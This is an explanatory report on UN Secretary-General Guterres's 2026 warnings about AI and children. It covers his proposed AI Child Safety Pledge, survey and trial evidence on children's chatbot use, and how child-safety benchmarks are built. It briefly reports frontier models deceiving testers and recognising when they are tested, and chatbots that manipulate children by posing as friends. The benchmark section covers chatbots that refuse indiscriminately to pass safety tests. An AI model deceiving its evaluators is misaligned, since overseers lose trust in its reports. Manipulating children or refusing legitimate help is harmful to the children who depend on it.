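# Guterres's November 2026 call for AI governance and his warning about children

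## What Guterres said in Paris and where the warning came from

On 10 November 2026, as the Paris Peace Forum opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for governance of artificial intelligence (AI) before it escapes human control. He also warned that children face it "like guinea pigs" (*como cobayas*), without guarantees of protection. Both remarks come from a Paris dispatch by the Spanish news agency EFE, which Paraguay's ABC Color published as *Guterres pide gobernanza para la IA* (2026). In the opening sentence, EFE put only *como cobayas* in quotation marks and paraphrased the rest, so the phrase about AI escaping human control may be the agency's wording rather than Guterres's.

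A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, replying to what a person types or says. ChatGPT is the best known. Today's chatbots compose each reply as it is needed, using patterns learned from enormous amounts of text, so nobody at the company has read a given answer before the user does. A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a person uses, for friendship, romance or emotional support, so a child can turn a homework helper into a companion by confiding in it.

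Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI governance means the rules, institutions and checks that determine how people build, release and use AI, and who is responsible for harm. A call for AI governance may be a call for a treaty, a national law or only public promises from companies, and Guterres has asked for more than one of these at different times.

### The setting, and an open question about the message

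The Paris Peace Forum, which is not a UN body, has brought together governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups every year since 2018. It aims to revive and strengthen global governance and to get countries to cooperate on pressing problems, according to Euronews' *Macron advocates global cooperation at the Paris Peace Forum's 6th annual summit* (2023). The ninth forum took place on 10 and 11 November 2026 under the theme "From sovereignty to cooperation". Xinhua's *Paris Peace Forum urges global cooperation amid rising pressures on multilateralism* (2026) reported more than 350 speakers and 80 sessions in four tracks: peace and geopolitics, the planet, development, and emerging technologies. Philippe Etienne, the Forum's president, explained the theme by arguing that a sovereign state also has a responsibility to cooperate, and he urged countries to try new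 approaches where traditional ones have stalled.

Children had a larger place at the Forum than in earlier years. Alongside the main programme, the organisers held its first Child Summit, on children's protection, health and education. PMNCH's *Child Summit (Paris Peace Forum)* (2026), an announcement from a maternal and child health partnership based at the World Health Organization, promised three initiatives to address problems including emerging technologies and falling development aid. A few days before the Forum, Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA en centro* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron was putting the protection of minors from AI at the centre of the event. Catherine Russell, the head of the UN children's agency UNICEF, told the Child Summit that technology was reshaping childhood "faster than safeguards can keep pace" (Russell,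 *Unicef Executive Director Catherine Russell Remarks At the Paris Peace Forum*, 2026). Participants also launched a Children First Declaration that day.

The Guterres remarks that EFE reported could have come from either of two occasions on 10 November. One was the Forum's opening session, which played a video message from him. The event's programme, Paris Peace Forum's *2026 Forum* (2026), scheduled that session for 9:00 to 9:30. In Xinhua's two-sentence summary of the message, Guterres described sovereignty as a core principle of the UN Charter, said that states need cooperation to safeguard it, and called for a networked, multipolar world grounded in international law. The summary doesn't mention AI or children, and neither does the agency's French-language account, Xinhua's *Le Forum de Paris sur la paix appelle à la coopération* (2026), which covers the same points.

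This is weak evidence that the warning came in a separate message to the Child Summit. The subject fits that meeting better, and a reporter who had just heard the Secretary-General compare children to laboratory animals would probably have mentioned it. But a two-sentence summary leaves out most of any speech, and the Forum had a whole track on emerging technologies, so a passage on AI could also have fit the opening. ABC Color posted EFE's dispatch at about 12:15 p.m. Paris time, so the timing fits either occasion. EFE's opening sentence gives the day and the city but not the event.

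Guterres had made both points before, so the answer would change little about the substance. It would matter for the exact wording, especially for what he meant by AI escaping human control, which could be anything from slow legislation to machines that resist being switched off.

Other speeches from the same months are the best guide to that. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Guterres described systems that write code, act online and make choices "with less and less human oversight". He argued that existing institutions, which suit machines that follow commands, are not ready for machines that decide (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). On 16 September he spoke of a "runaway" AI (*desbocada*, in EFE's Spanish) and asked governments to take responsibility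 and promote a "global and coordinated" vision, according to ABC Color's *Guterres pide responsabilidad a los gobiernos y una visión global* (2026). Two weeks after Paris, he told the Security Council that humans must keep control over the use of force and that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

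In most of these passages, "control" means that people still make the important decisions and that institutions keep up with the technology. The more dramatic meaning, in which a system works against its operators, comes mainly from the scientists who advise the UN. In *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News report on the Geneva meeting, Johnson quoted Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, on "highly concerning" tests in which frontier models proved able to deceive humans and to recognise when they were being tested. The panel had also warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm "on its own". Guterres had access to this advice and may have drawn on it for his call in Paris, but EFE's paraphrase is too short to tell.

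### From "test subject" to "guinea pigs"

Guterres has warned about AI for most of a decade, but the emphasis on children is newer. In his first address to the opening of the General Assembly, in 2017, he called AI a "game changer" for development that might also disrupt labour markets, global security and "the very fabric of societies". Guterres later said that only two other leaders used the term "artificial intelligence" that year.

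Guterres made the comparison with an experiment at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying, "No child should be a test subject for unregulated AI." Macron took up the point at the same event and promised to make protecting children from AI and digital abuse a priority of France's presidency of the G7, the group of large industrialised democracies. The Child Summit nine months later is consistent with that promise.

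Guterres reworded the warning in Geneva on 6 July, saying "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI." This time he supported it by arguing that society requires proof that a medicine is safe before it reaches a child, and tests every toy, but AI reached children's learning, friendships and most private questions "before anyone asked what it would do to them". Earlier in the speech he had described AI as an experiment on whole societies, conducted without a plan or consent.

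That last point gives the image its force, but it is also where the image fits badly. A laboratory animal is part of a study that somebody designed to answer a question, and somebody records the results. Guterres complains that nobody planned this experiment. If he is right, children bear the risks of a trial without any assurance that anyone will learn from it.

The warning contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that companies gave children access before questions about safety were raised, and the second is that children are being harmed. In Geneva Guterres spoke of children "deceived by machines posing as friends", of children steered toward self-harm, and of abuse images "made at the touch of a button". He gave no figures for any of these and named no cases. The first claim could be true even if the harm turned out to be rare, and it would still be an argument for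 testing, because without tests nobody would know that the harm was rare.

Guterres's reported wording had also changed by November. In New Delhi and Geneva, he said what should not happen to a child. In EFE's account of Paris, children are already in the position of guinea pigs, which is a stronger claim. EFE quoted only the two words, so the change may be Guterres's or the reporter's. EFE also used a different Spanish word for guinea pig. ABC Color's *La ONU propone un pacto mundial para proteger a los niños* (2026) shows that EFE translated the Geneva line with *conejillo de indias*, but in November it used *cobayas*. A message recorded in French would explain the switch, because the French word is *cobaye*, which the Swiss agency ATS had used in July in La Télé's *Guterres propose un pacte ONU pour la sécurité des enfants* (2026). But *cobaya* is also an everyday word in Spain, so the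 switch is weak evidence that the message was in French.

### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The Geneva speech also contained a proposal, which Guterres called the AI Child Safety Pledge. It consists of three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

- Prove it is safe: before a company releases a system accessible to children, it must test the system for dangers to children in particular and accept independent oversight.
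- Zero tolerance for sexual abuse: companies must keep their AI from producing sexual images of children, and must also find such images, report them and take them down.
- Never leave a child in crisis alone: if a child seems to be in distress, the system must stop and put the child in touch with a real person who can help.

The first rule calls for pre-access testing, a check that an AI system is safe for children before they can use it. This directly addresses the guinea-pig complaint. The rule covers any system accessible to children, including those not made for them, so a general-purpose chatbot built for office workers falls under it if nothing effective stops a ten-year-old from opening it. The other two rules apply mostly after release, when a user asks for an illegal image or a conversation becomes disturbing.

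In the speech, Guterres did not set a standard for "safe", name a body to carry out the independent oversight or say what counts as a sign of distress. He also gave no deadline for companies to comply and no penalty for those that don't. He did include a date in another proposal in the same speech, the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which calls for every major AI company to commit to powering its data centres with renewable energy by 2030.

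Press reports made the pledge sound firmer than it was. EFE called it an international pact (*pacto*), ATS also called it a *pacte*, and ABC Color's headline attributed it to the UN as a whole. It was a proposal from Guterres, and the member states had not voted on it. Johnson wrote that Guterres had called for nations to adopt the pledge, but in the UN's text of the speech the first two rules begin with "no company". A company that signs a pledge makes a promise about its own products, while a government that adopts one would still have to decide how to make companies follow it. The Geneva meeting could not have settled the matter by treaty because, according to GDN Online, the organisers had not set out to produce one.

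### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Guterres could not have imposed the pledge on anyone. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer and gives the office one notable political power. Under Article 99, Secretaries-General may bring to the Security Council any matter they think may threaten international peace and security. Otherwise they rely mostly on influence, which they can use by speaking, bringing people together, commissioning advice and putting proposals to governments.

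In 2023, an advisory body that Guterres set up called for the world to govern AI together. In 2024, member states agreed the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres cites as the mandate for the UN's current work on AI. More than 20 countries accepted an invitation to nominate centres for a network that would help poorer countries build AI skills. Guterres also promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Companies have been slower to respond. Two weeks after launching an environmental initiative, Guterres could report only that "a few companies have taken first steps".

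States make the law. They can negotiate a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it. The Security Council can make decisions that every UN member must carry out, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The General Assembly can pass resolutions, but on matters like this they are only recommendations. Even a treaty would not normally bind an AI company directly. A government would have to write the obligation into national law and then enforce it. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. He was appealing to the governments represented there, because they can regulate companies and the Secretary-General cannot.

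Guterres also has little time left in office. UN News' *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (2026) described his January speech on the year's priorities as his last of its kind, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, just over seven weeks after the Paris message. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson. His successor will be in office by then and will have no obligation to take up the pledge.

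## How children use AI and what is known about its effects

Guterres's warning depends on the claim that children use AI widely before anyone knows how it affects them. Surveys show that teenagers do use it widely in most places where researchers have asked. The claim that nobody knows the effects is too strong for schoolwork, which researchers have studied in dozens of experiments. It is close to right for companion chatbots, because hardly any experiments on them have included anyone under 18.

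### How many children use AI, and for what

UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), a brief by UNICEF's research office, provides the estimate with the widest geographical reach. It estimates that at least 20 million children had used AI across ten countries (Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia). In each country, interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, and about 1,000 parents or caregivers. They asked whether the child had ever used AI, and gave ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI among the examples. Between 18% and 50% of children said yes, depending on the country. UNICEF converted these percentages into a headcount using survey weights, which record how many children each respondent represents.

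The 20 million figure is a poor guide to regular use because it counts a child who tried ChatGPT once the same as one who uses it every night. It also leaves out everyone under 12, and the number who have tried AI has almost certainly grown since the interviews ended in early 2025. UNICEF reported that children were over three times more likely than their parents to be AI users, comparing the 38% of children who had ever used AI with 12% of parents. That comparison doesn't measure how fast either group adopted AI.

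Surveys in richer countries mostly found higher use. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers in the United States for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*. EU Kids Online (2026), a network of academic researchers, questioned 25,592 children in 17 European countries. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covered the United Kingdom in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). The table compares their main results with UNICEF's.

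| Survey | Who answered | When | Share using AI | Personal or emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF Innocenti | Internet users aged 12–17, ten countries | Ended early 2025 | 38% had ever used it | 11% of AI users sought advice about worries |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17, United States | Autumn 2025 | 64% | 12% for emotional support or advice |
| EU Kids Online | Ages 9–16, 17 European countries | 2025 | About 70% | 15% for health and fitness advice, or to share worries |
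| Ofcom | Ages 8–17, United Kingdom | Published May 2026 | 56% | 11% as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |

Use rises with age. In UNICEF's ten countries, 33% of children aged 12 to 14 had used AI, compared with 44% of those aged 15 to 17. In the UK, the share reaches 66% at ages 16 and 17. Use also varies widely between European countries, from about 40% to nearly everyone. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reports 94% for Austria and almost 100% for the Czech Republic. None of these surveys covers children under eight, so the evidence that use is "widespread" applies only to older children and teenagers.

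About three in ten teenagers in the American survey used chatbots every day. According to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, more than half of those daily users did so at least several times a day. A later EU Kids Online (2026) study of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries found that about two-thirds used AI tools regularly.

Most of this use is for school or for looking things up. Among the children in UNICEF's survey who used AI, 60% had used it for homework and 47% to find information. In the United States, 54% of all teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with its help.

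Estimates of companionship vary much more, mainly because researchers ask different questions. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, reports a 2026 Common Sense Media survey in which 5% of young people in the EU used AI for companionship, while their parents guessed 20%. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites a survey in which roughly three-quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, but its definition included general chatbots when teenagers talk to them about their day. The American figure (12%) and the British figure (11%) come from plainer questions and are probably a better guide to how many children confide in a chatbot. Even these smaller shares amount to many children in a country with millions of teenagers.

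### Effects on learning

Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), published in Education Week on the day of Guterres's Paris remarks, reported on a new review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. They searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that could test cause and effect. In most of the 52, researchers randomly assigned people to use an AI tool or join a comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the tool. The other studies used comparison groups that were not randomly assigned.

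Of the 52 papers, 42 tested tools that students use themselves. Only 17 of those 42 included school pupils, according to the review's sample descriptions, and the rest studied university students or other adults. The youngest pupils whose grade the review specifies were in fifth grade, about ten years old.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a trial in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used a standard chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They got better marks during practice, but their performance fell by 17% when they later sat an exam without the chatbot. Other students used a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, which reduced the harm. The harm therefore came from letting students get answers without doing the work.

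Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside an experiment. They analysed 3.2 million interactions on an American mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release, and compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

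There is also good evidence of benefits. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 took part in an eight-week trial in which teachers built Google's Gemini Guided Learning into half of their mathematics lessons. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals their teacher had set. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already strong gained more. Google helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

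Other trials found little benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8. The pupils practised more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages of text. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

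The English trial suggests that students are poor judges of how much they have learned, so their survey answers may be weak evidence of whether AI helps them learn. About a quarter of American teenagers told McClain and colleagues that chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for their schoolwork, and they may be right that the work got done faster.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems to help students more when they use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. They found no evidence on whether any gains last over the long term. Langreo (2026) likewise reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects vary with the child's age and the skill in question.

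Readers should distrust reviews that confidently report benefits from AI in education. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes 39 papers that pool earlier studies on the subject, and all 39 report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including references to papers that do not exist. One of the pooled studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically invited research on benefits. O'Neill's own analysis of 44 better-designed experiments was producing much less favourable results.

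### Companion chatbots, loneliness and dependence

The evidence on companionship is much weaker for children, because the participants in trials are mostly adults. Cachia and colleagues (2025) tested a wellbeing app for six weeks in a trial with 486 American undergraduates. Compared with usual care, the app increased resilience and belonging and reduced loneliness, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Chan and colleagues (2026) had university students discuss social dilemmas with an AI companion every day for two weeks, while a control group kept journals. The students with companions became more confident in social situations. Both trials showed benefits, but for young adults using tools designed for their wellbeing.

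In a third trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. Overall, the two groups ended up no different in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Other results are more worrying but harder to interpret. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of research on teenagers and human-like AI, cites Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This could be because heavy use causes loneliness or because lonely people use chatbots more. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* also notes that findings about young adults do not necessarily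 apply to adolescents.

Studies with "adolescents" in the title may not show how AI affects children. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a pooled analysis of studies on "adolescents and young adults", covers people aged 15 to 39. A result for that group could come almost entirely from people in their twenties and thirties.

The best experiment with minors tested reactions to sample chatbot conversations, not the effects of using an AI companion. Kim and colleagues showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two short conversations between a student and a chatbot about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend and told the student that it cared. In the other, it gave similar advice but explained that AI has no feelings. Children more often preferred the friendly version. They rated their emotional closeness to it at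 3.62 out of 5, against 2.83 for the other. Those who preferred it had weaker relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than other children in the study.

This is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot more attractive to vulnerable children by changing how it talks. The study did not test whether the attraction harms them, since the children only read the conversations and nobody followed up with them afterwards.

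Researchers have studied accounts of harm to teenagers on Reddit, a discussion site. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. The posters, who gave their ages as 13 to 17, described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found similar themes of attachment and dependence in a wider set of discussions relevant to teenagers. Both analyses show that some teenagers believe they have a problem with companion chatbots, but they cannot show how common the problem is, because people who have it are more likely to post about it.

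Studies that follow the same children over time can at least show whether mental health problems or dependence on AI came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, describes one such study of adolescents in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. That counts against the simplest worry, that a healthy child starts using a chatbot and becomes depressed. The finding does not settle whether a child who is already struggling gets worse, or recovers more slowly, by turning to a chatbot instead of a person. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a pooled analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions, so which comes first is still disputed.

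Dependence is also hard to measure. According to the same scoping review, many questionnaires borrow from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and some may fail to distinguish emotional attachment from ordinary reliance on a useful tool. A teenager who would struggle to write an essay without ChatGPT and one who can't sleep without talking to it could get similar scores.

Companion chatbots are suspected of harming minors, on grounds serious enough to investigate. Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides have added to the suspicion, but each concerns one child, so they can't show how common such harm is. No trial has shown a lasting benefit to minors from these products either. As with schoolwork, the purpose of use matters. Nagata and colleagues found the strongest links with poor mental health among people who used AI for social or emotional needs, while use for learning was generally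 unrelated to it.

### The guinea-pig argument

The argument behind "guinea pigs" has four premises: children's exposure to AI is widespread, the effects are unknown, nobody consented, and nobody is measuring the effects. If all four hold, companies are experimenting on children without any of the protections an experiment requires.

The surveys indicate that exposure to AI is widespread among teenagers. Guterres was right that generative AI reached classrooms before anyone had good evidence on its effects. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and the earliest trials of generative AI with students in the Stanford review date from 2024. But the effects were no longer entirely "unknown" by November 2026, because researchers knew that an unrestricted chatbot can damage learning and that a structured one can improve it. They still don't know the long-term effects, the effects on young children,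 or how companion chatbots affect minors.

Many teenagers use chatbots deliberately and like them, so the premise about consent is too strong if it means that nobody chose. In the American survey, 36% of teenagers expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, and 15% expected a negative one. But someone has to understand a risk to consent to it, and in research with children that usually includes a parent. About half of American parents said that their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. In most of UNICEF's ten countries, at least three in four parents had never used AI themselves. EU Kids Online also points out that companies have built AI into platforms that children already use, which limits children's choice.

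AI can affect children who don't know it is being used. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to secondary school teachers in Türkiye for a semester, in a trial of 193 teachers and 2,816 students. The teachers used it mainly to make teaching materials, and mostly accepted its output with little revision. Nobody told the students about the assistant, yet their motivation and confidence fell. Average exam scores did not change.

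The surveys and trials above show that "nobody is measuring" is false as it stands. UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) also describes its work with partners to build up independent testing that puts children first. The stronger complaint is that the research isn't connected to any decision about the products. If a study finds harm, it is published in a journal, and the company can ignore it. Researchers also have to work from volunteers, surveys and Reddit posts, because the companies hold the records of what children actually say to chatbots.

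A researcher who gives a chatbot to 300 children faces more checks than a company that gives it to millions, because the rules apply to people doing research. Kim and colleagues needed approval from a university ethics board to show children two conversations of fewer than 200 words each, and they registered their plan in advance. McClain and colleagues got an outside ethics board to approve a questionnaire. OpenAI did not need such approval to offer ChatGPT to the public.

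The evidence on companion chatbots is thin, probably in part because researchers who suspect that these chatbots harm lonely 13-year-olds would find it hard to justify assigning such children to use one, even though the children can open a companion app themselves.

A trial also has a control group, people who don't get the treatment. Children who don't use AI make a poor control group because they differ from users in other ways. In UNICEF's survey, users had better digital skills in every country and more educated parents in half of the countries. Someone who simply compared the two groups could easily attribute to AI advantages that users already had. Where nearly every child uses AI, as in the Czech Republic, few non-users are left to compare. Schools that ban AI could provide a new comparison if someone collects the same results from similar schools that don't.

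Finally, an independent committee monitors a trial's results while it is running and can end it if harm passes a level that the researchers agreed in advance. Companies do change or withdraw products after complaints, but there is no agreed level of lost sleep or failed exams at which a chatbot has to stop serving children, so people argue about what to do again after each new finding.

Children are less protected than trial participants in most of the ways that matter. But more is known about AI and schoolwork than calling them guinea pigs suggests.

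### Is it reasonable to demand evidence first?

Like most technologies, television, video games and smartphones reached children without a trial first, and adults have worried about each of them. EU Kids Online warns that hype and "moral and media panic" often dominate the debate about children and AI while evidence remains limited. A critic could argue that Guterres chose comparisons that suit his case when he mentioned medicines and toys, because books and television programmes also shape what children believe and feel, and few people would want a regulator to approve each of them.

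The objection has some force, since a chatbot that explains fractions is closer to a textbook than to a drug. It is weaker for a chatbot that stores a child's secrets and sends messages such as "I care about you". Parents and critics can watch a television programme and complain about it because it is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot adapts to each child in a private conversation.

The record of earlier technologies isn't reassuring either. The share of European children who had been upset by something online in the past month rose from 7% in 2020 to 23% in the latest EU Kids Online survey. In the UK, Ofcom found that nearly three-quarters of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen harmful content online, almost the same share as before new safety rules came into force. These figures cover the whole internet and don't isolate a cause, but they suggest that it takes a long time to make a product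 safe after children have adopted it.

A different objection is that withholding AI can harm children. If the gains in Sierra Leone are real, pupils there will do worse in mathematics for as long as they have to wait for a safety certificate. Children also use AI to translate, and to understand things that nobody at home can explain. UNICEF wants safer systems, but its first recommendation is to close the "AI divide" between and within countries. It also found that children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI, and warned that too much restriction may deprive children of the chance to develop digital skills.

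Supporters of testing can reply that the Sierra Leone result came from a test, in which researchers tried a particular product with teachers in charge and measured what happened. A cautious government would ask for roughly the same. But this doesn't address what children would lose by waiting for general chatbots to be tested, which the AI Child Safety Pledge would also cover if children can reach them. That loss depends on how long the testing takes and on what children would use in the meantime.

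The case for requiring evidence first is therefore much stronger for some products than for others, and a single rule for all AI would not reflect that difference. The case is strongest for chatbots that act as a child's friend, because there are reasons to suspect harm and no trial has shown a lasting benefit to minors. It is weakest for tutoring supervised by a teacher, because some evidence supports its benefits and an adult is present to notice problems.

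Chatbots also change faster than long-term studies can be completed. Kreijkes and colleagues tested a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4. OpenAI had replaced both models with newer ones well before November 2026. A trial that followed children for two years would report on a product that most of them had stopped using, and a company can change overnight how its chatbot talks. Proof of safety would have to come quickly enough to keep up with new models, which probably rules out waiting for long-term evidence, the kind that is most lacking.

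## Testing AI for safety before children can use it

The pledge's first rule requires child-specific testing and independent oversight of AI before release. Guterres defended it by comparing AI with medicines and toys. The comparisons are only partly accurate, but they help show what a chatbot test would need.

### Medicines and toys

A company that develops a medicine tests it in the laboratory and on animals, and then on people. Early trials use small groups to look for a safe dose, and later trials compare larger groups of patients who take the medicine with patients who don't. The company pays for the trials, but a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the results and can keep the medicine off the market. The regulator also collects reports of side effects after approval, because a rare side effect may not show up until a large number of people have taken it.

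Doctors often give children medicines that regulators have approved only for adults, so Guterres overstated the protection when he said that no medicine reaches a child until someone has proved it safe. Such "off-label" prescribing is legal, and it is common partly because companies long had little reason to run trials on children. The doctor has to work out a dose from adult trials, smaller studies and experience. A ten-year-old who uses a general chatbot built for adults is in a similar position, except that no doctor has chosen the chatbot for the child or is responsible for that choice.

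Regulators also weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits. They may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because the disease is worse. The pledge mentions only safety, so whoever sets the standard would have to decide how much risk the benefits justify.

Toys have simpler hazards. Testers drop a toy and pull at it, measure toxic chemicals, and check whether any loose part fits inside a cylinder about the size of a young child's throat. The United States generally requires an outside laboratory to test toys for children 12 and under. In the European Union, manufacturers can test most toys themselves if they follow the official standards. In both places, "we test every toy" means testing samples of each design. Samples are enough because the factory makes the rest the same way, and a bead that is too large to choke on will stay that size.

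A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so one child may get a safe answer to a question and another an unsafe answer to the same question. The company can also replace the underlying model, or change the hidden instructions that steer it, without the child noticing. Testing a few samples, as one would for a toy with a fixed design, would therefore prove very little, and any result would start to go out of date with the next update.

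### How a child-safety test works

Since early 2025, researchers have published several child-safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or scenarios for comparing AI models. They differ in many details but follow roughly the same steps.

Testers first decide what counts as harm, and at what age. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a benchmark from Singapore's government technology agency, uses six categories: danger, sex, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) has 100 questions for younger children and another 100 for teenagers. The largest category for younger children is help with illegal acts, which includes a lot of mischief, and the largest for teenagers is mental health crises and over-reliance on the chatbot. KORA, a project that publishes child-safety tests of AI, lists 26 risks and applies each to three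 age bands. It puts seven- to nine-year-olds in their own band because they think concretely and tend to trust anything that sounds authoritative.

A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" can pass one safety test and do badly on another, depending on how each test defines harm. Khoo and colleagues counted every refusal as a success. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) instead scored answers on several qualities, including emotional support and whether the language suited a child aged 7 to 11. By their standard, 83.8% of the answers to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance.

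Refusing to answer is the easiest way for a chatbot to pass a safety test. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested the grading in *CAREBench* on a dummy model that refused everything, and the graders accepted 99.9% of its replies. They say that the benchmark does not measure excessive refusal and recommend using it alongside tests that do. If a government adopted only a test like this, a company could comply with a chatbot that turns away a child who asks whether it matters that a friend called him a sissy.

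Next, the testers need children's questions. Khoo and colleagues had an unusually good source, the logs of two classroom chatbots, one of which held 26,525 prompts (whatever a user types). Some pupils had asked how to kiss, some how to build a bomb, and one whether their mother was right to call them a mistake. Arif and colleagues started from online posts in which parents and teachers described what children ask. For *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write many of the prompts in the style of a given age group. The youngest group was 0 to 6, an age range in which few children can type a question.

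A test full of obvious danger words can make a model look safer for children than it is. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, told six models that the user was a teenager, then compared how they handled requests about drugs, alcohol or sex with how they handled innocent-sounding requests for films and series. Qwen3.5-27B handled all of the first kind properly but gave unsuitable recommendations in 80% of the second, often suggesting titles rated for adults. When the researchers added the word "explicit" or "naughty" to the film requests, most of the models did better, largely because they refused more often. An adult-rated film is a mild harm for a 17-year-old, but the results suggest that some models react more to alarming words than to the user's age.

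A single question and answer also doesn't reflect how teenagers talk to chatbots, so newer tests run whole conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A second AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each chatbot. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager accepts the chatbot's refusal to give a diagnosis in one copy and keeps pressing in another. Because the copies are identical up to that point, comparing them isolates the effect of the teenager's behaviour.

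A single-turn test would have missed how answers got worse as conversations continued. When the simulated teenager pushed back, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnosis and by 9.7 on medication advice. Arif and colleagues found that answers to younger children also tended to get worse over five turns, especially from the weaker models. This was mainly because refusals became blunter and answers gave less emotional support, and they saw no general increase in harmful content.

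Somebody then has to grade thousands of replies. Jiao and colleagues used human graders, but most later tests use an AI model as the judge and check a sample of its grades against people's. Mock and colleagues' judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of the decisions they compared. But most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Only 58 concerned the quality of a relevant reply, and agreement on those was lower.

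When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent grade the same replies, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. The AI judges agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another, which is a reasonable standard for a judge. But because parents disagree, a chatbot could pass or fail a borderline case depending on which parent graded it.

AI judges may miss some kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they detect explicit harm, such as violence, better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. If the same is true of advice to children, a judge would tend to miss the subtle failures that are also hardest for chatbots to avoid.

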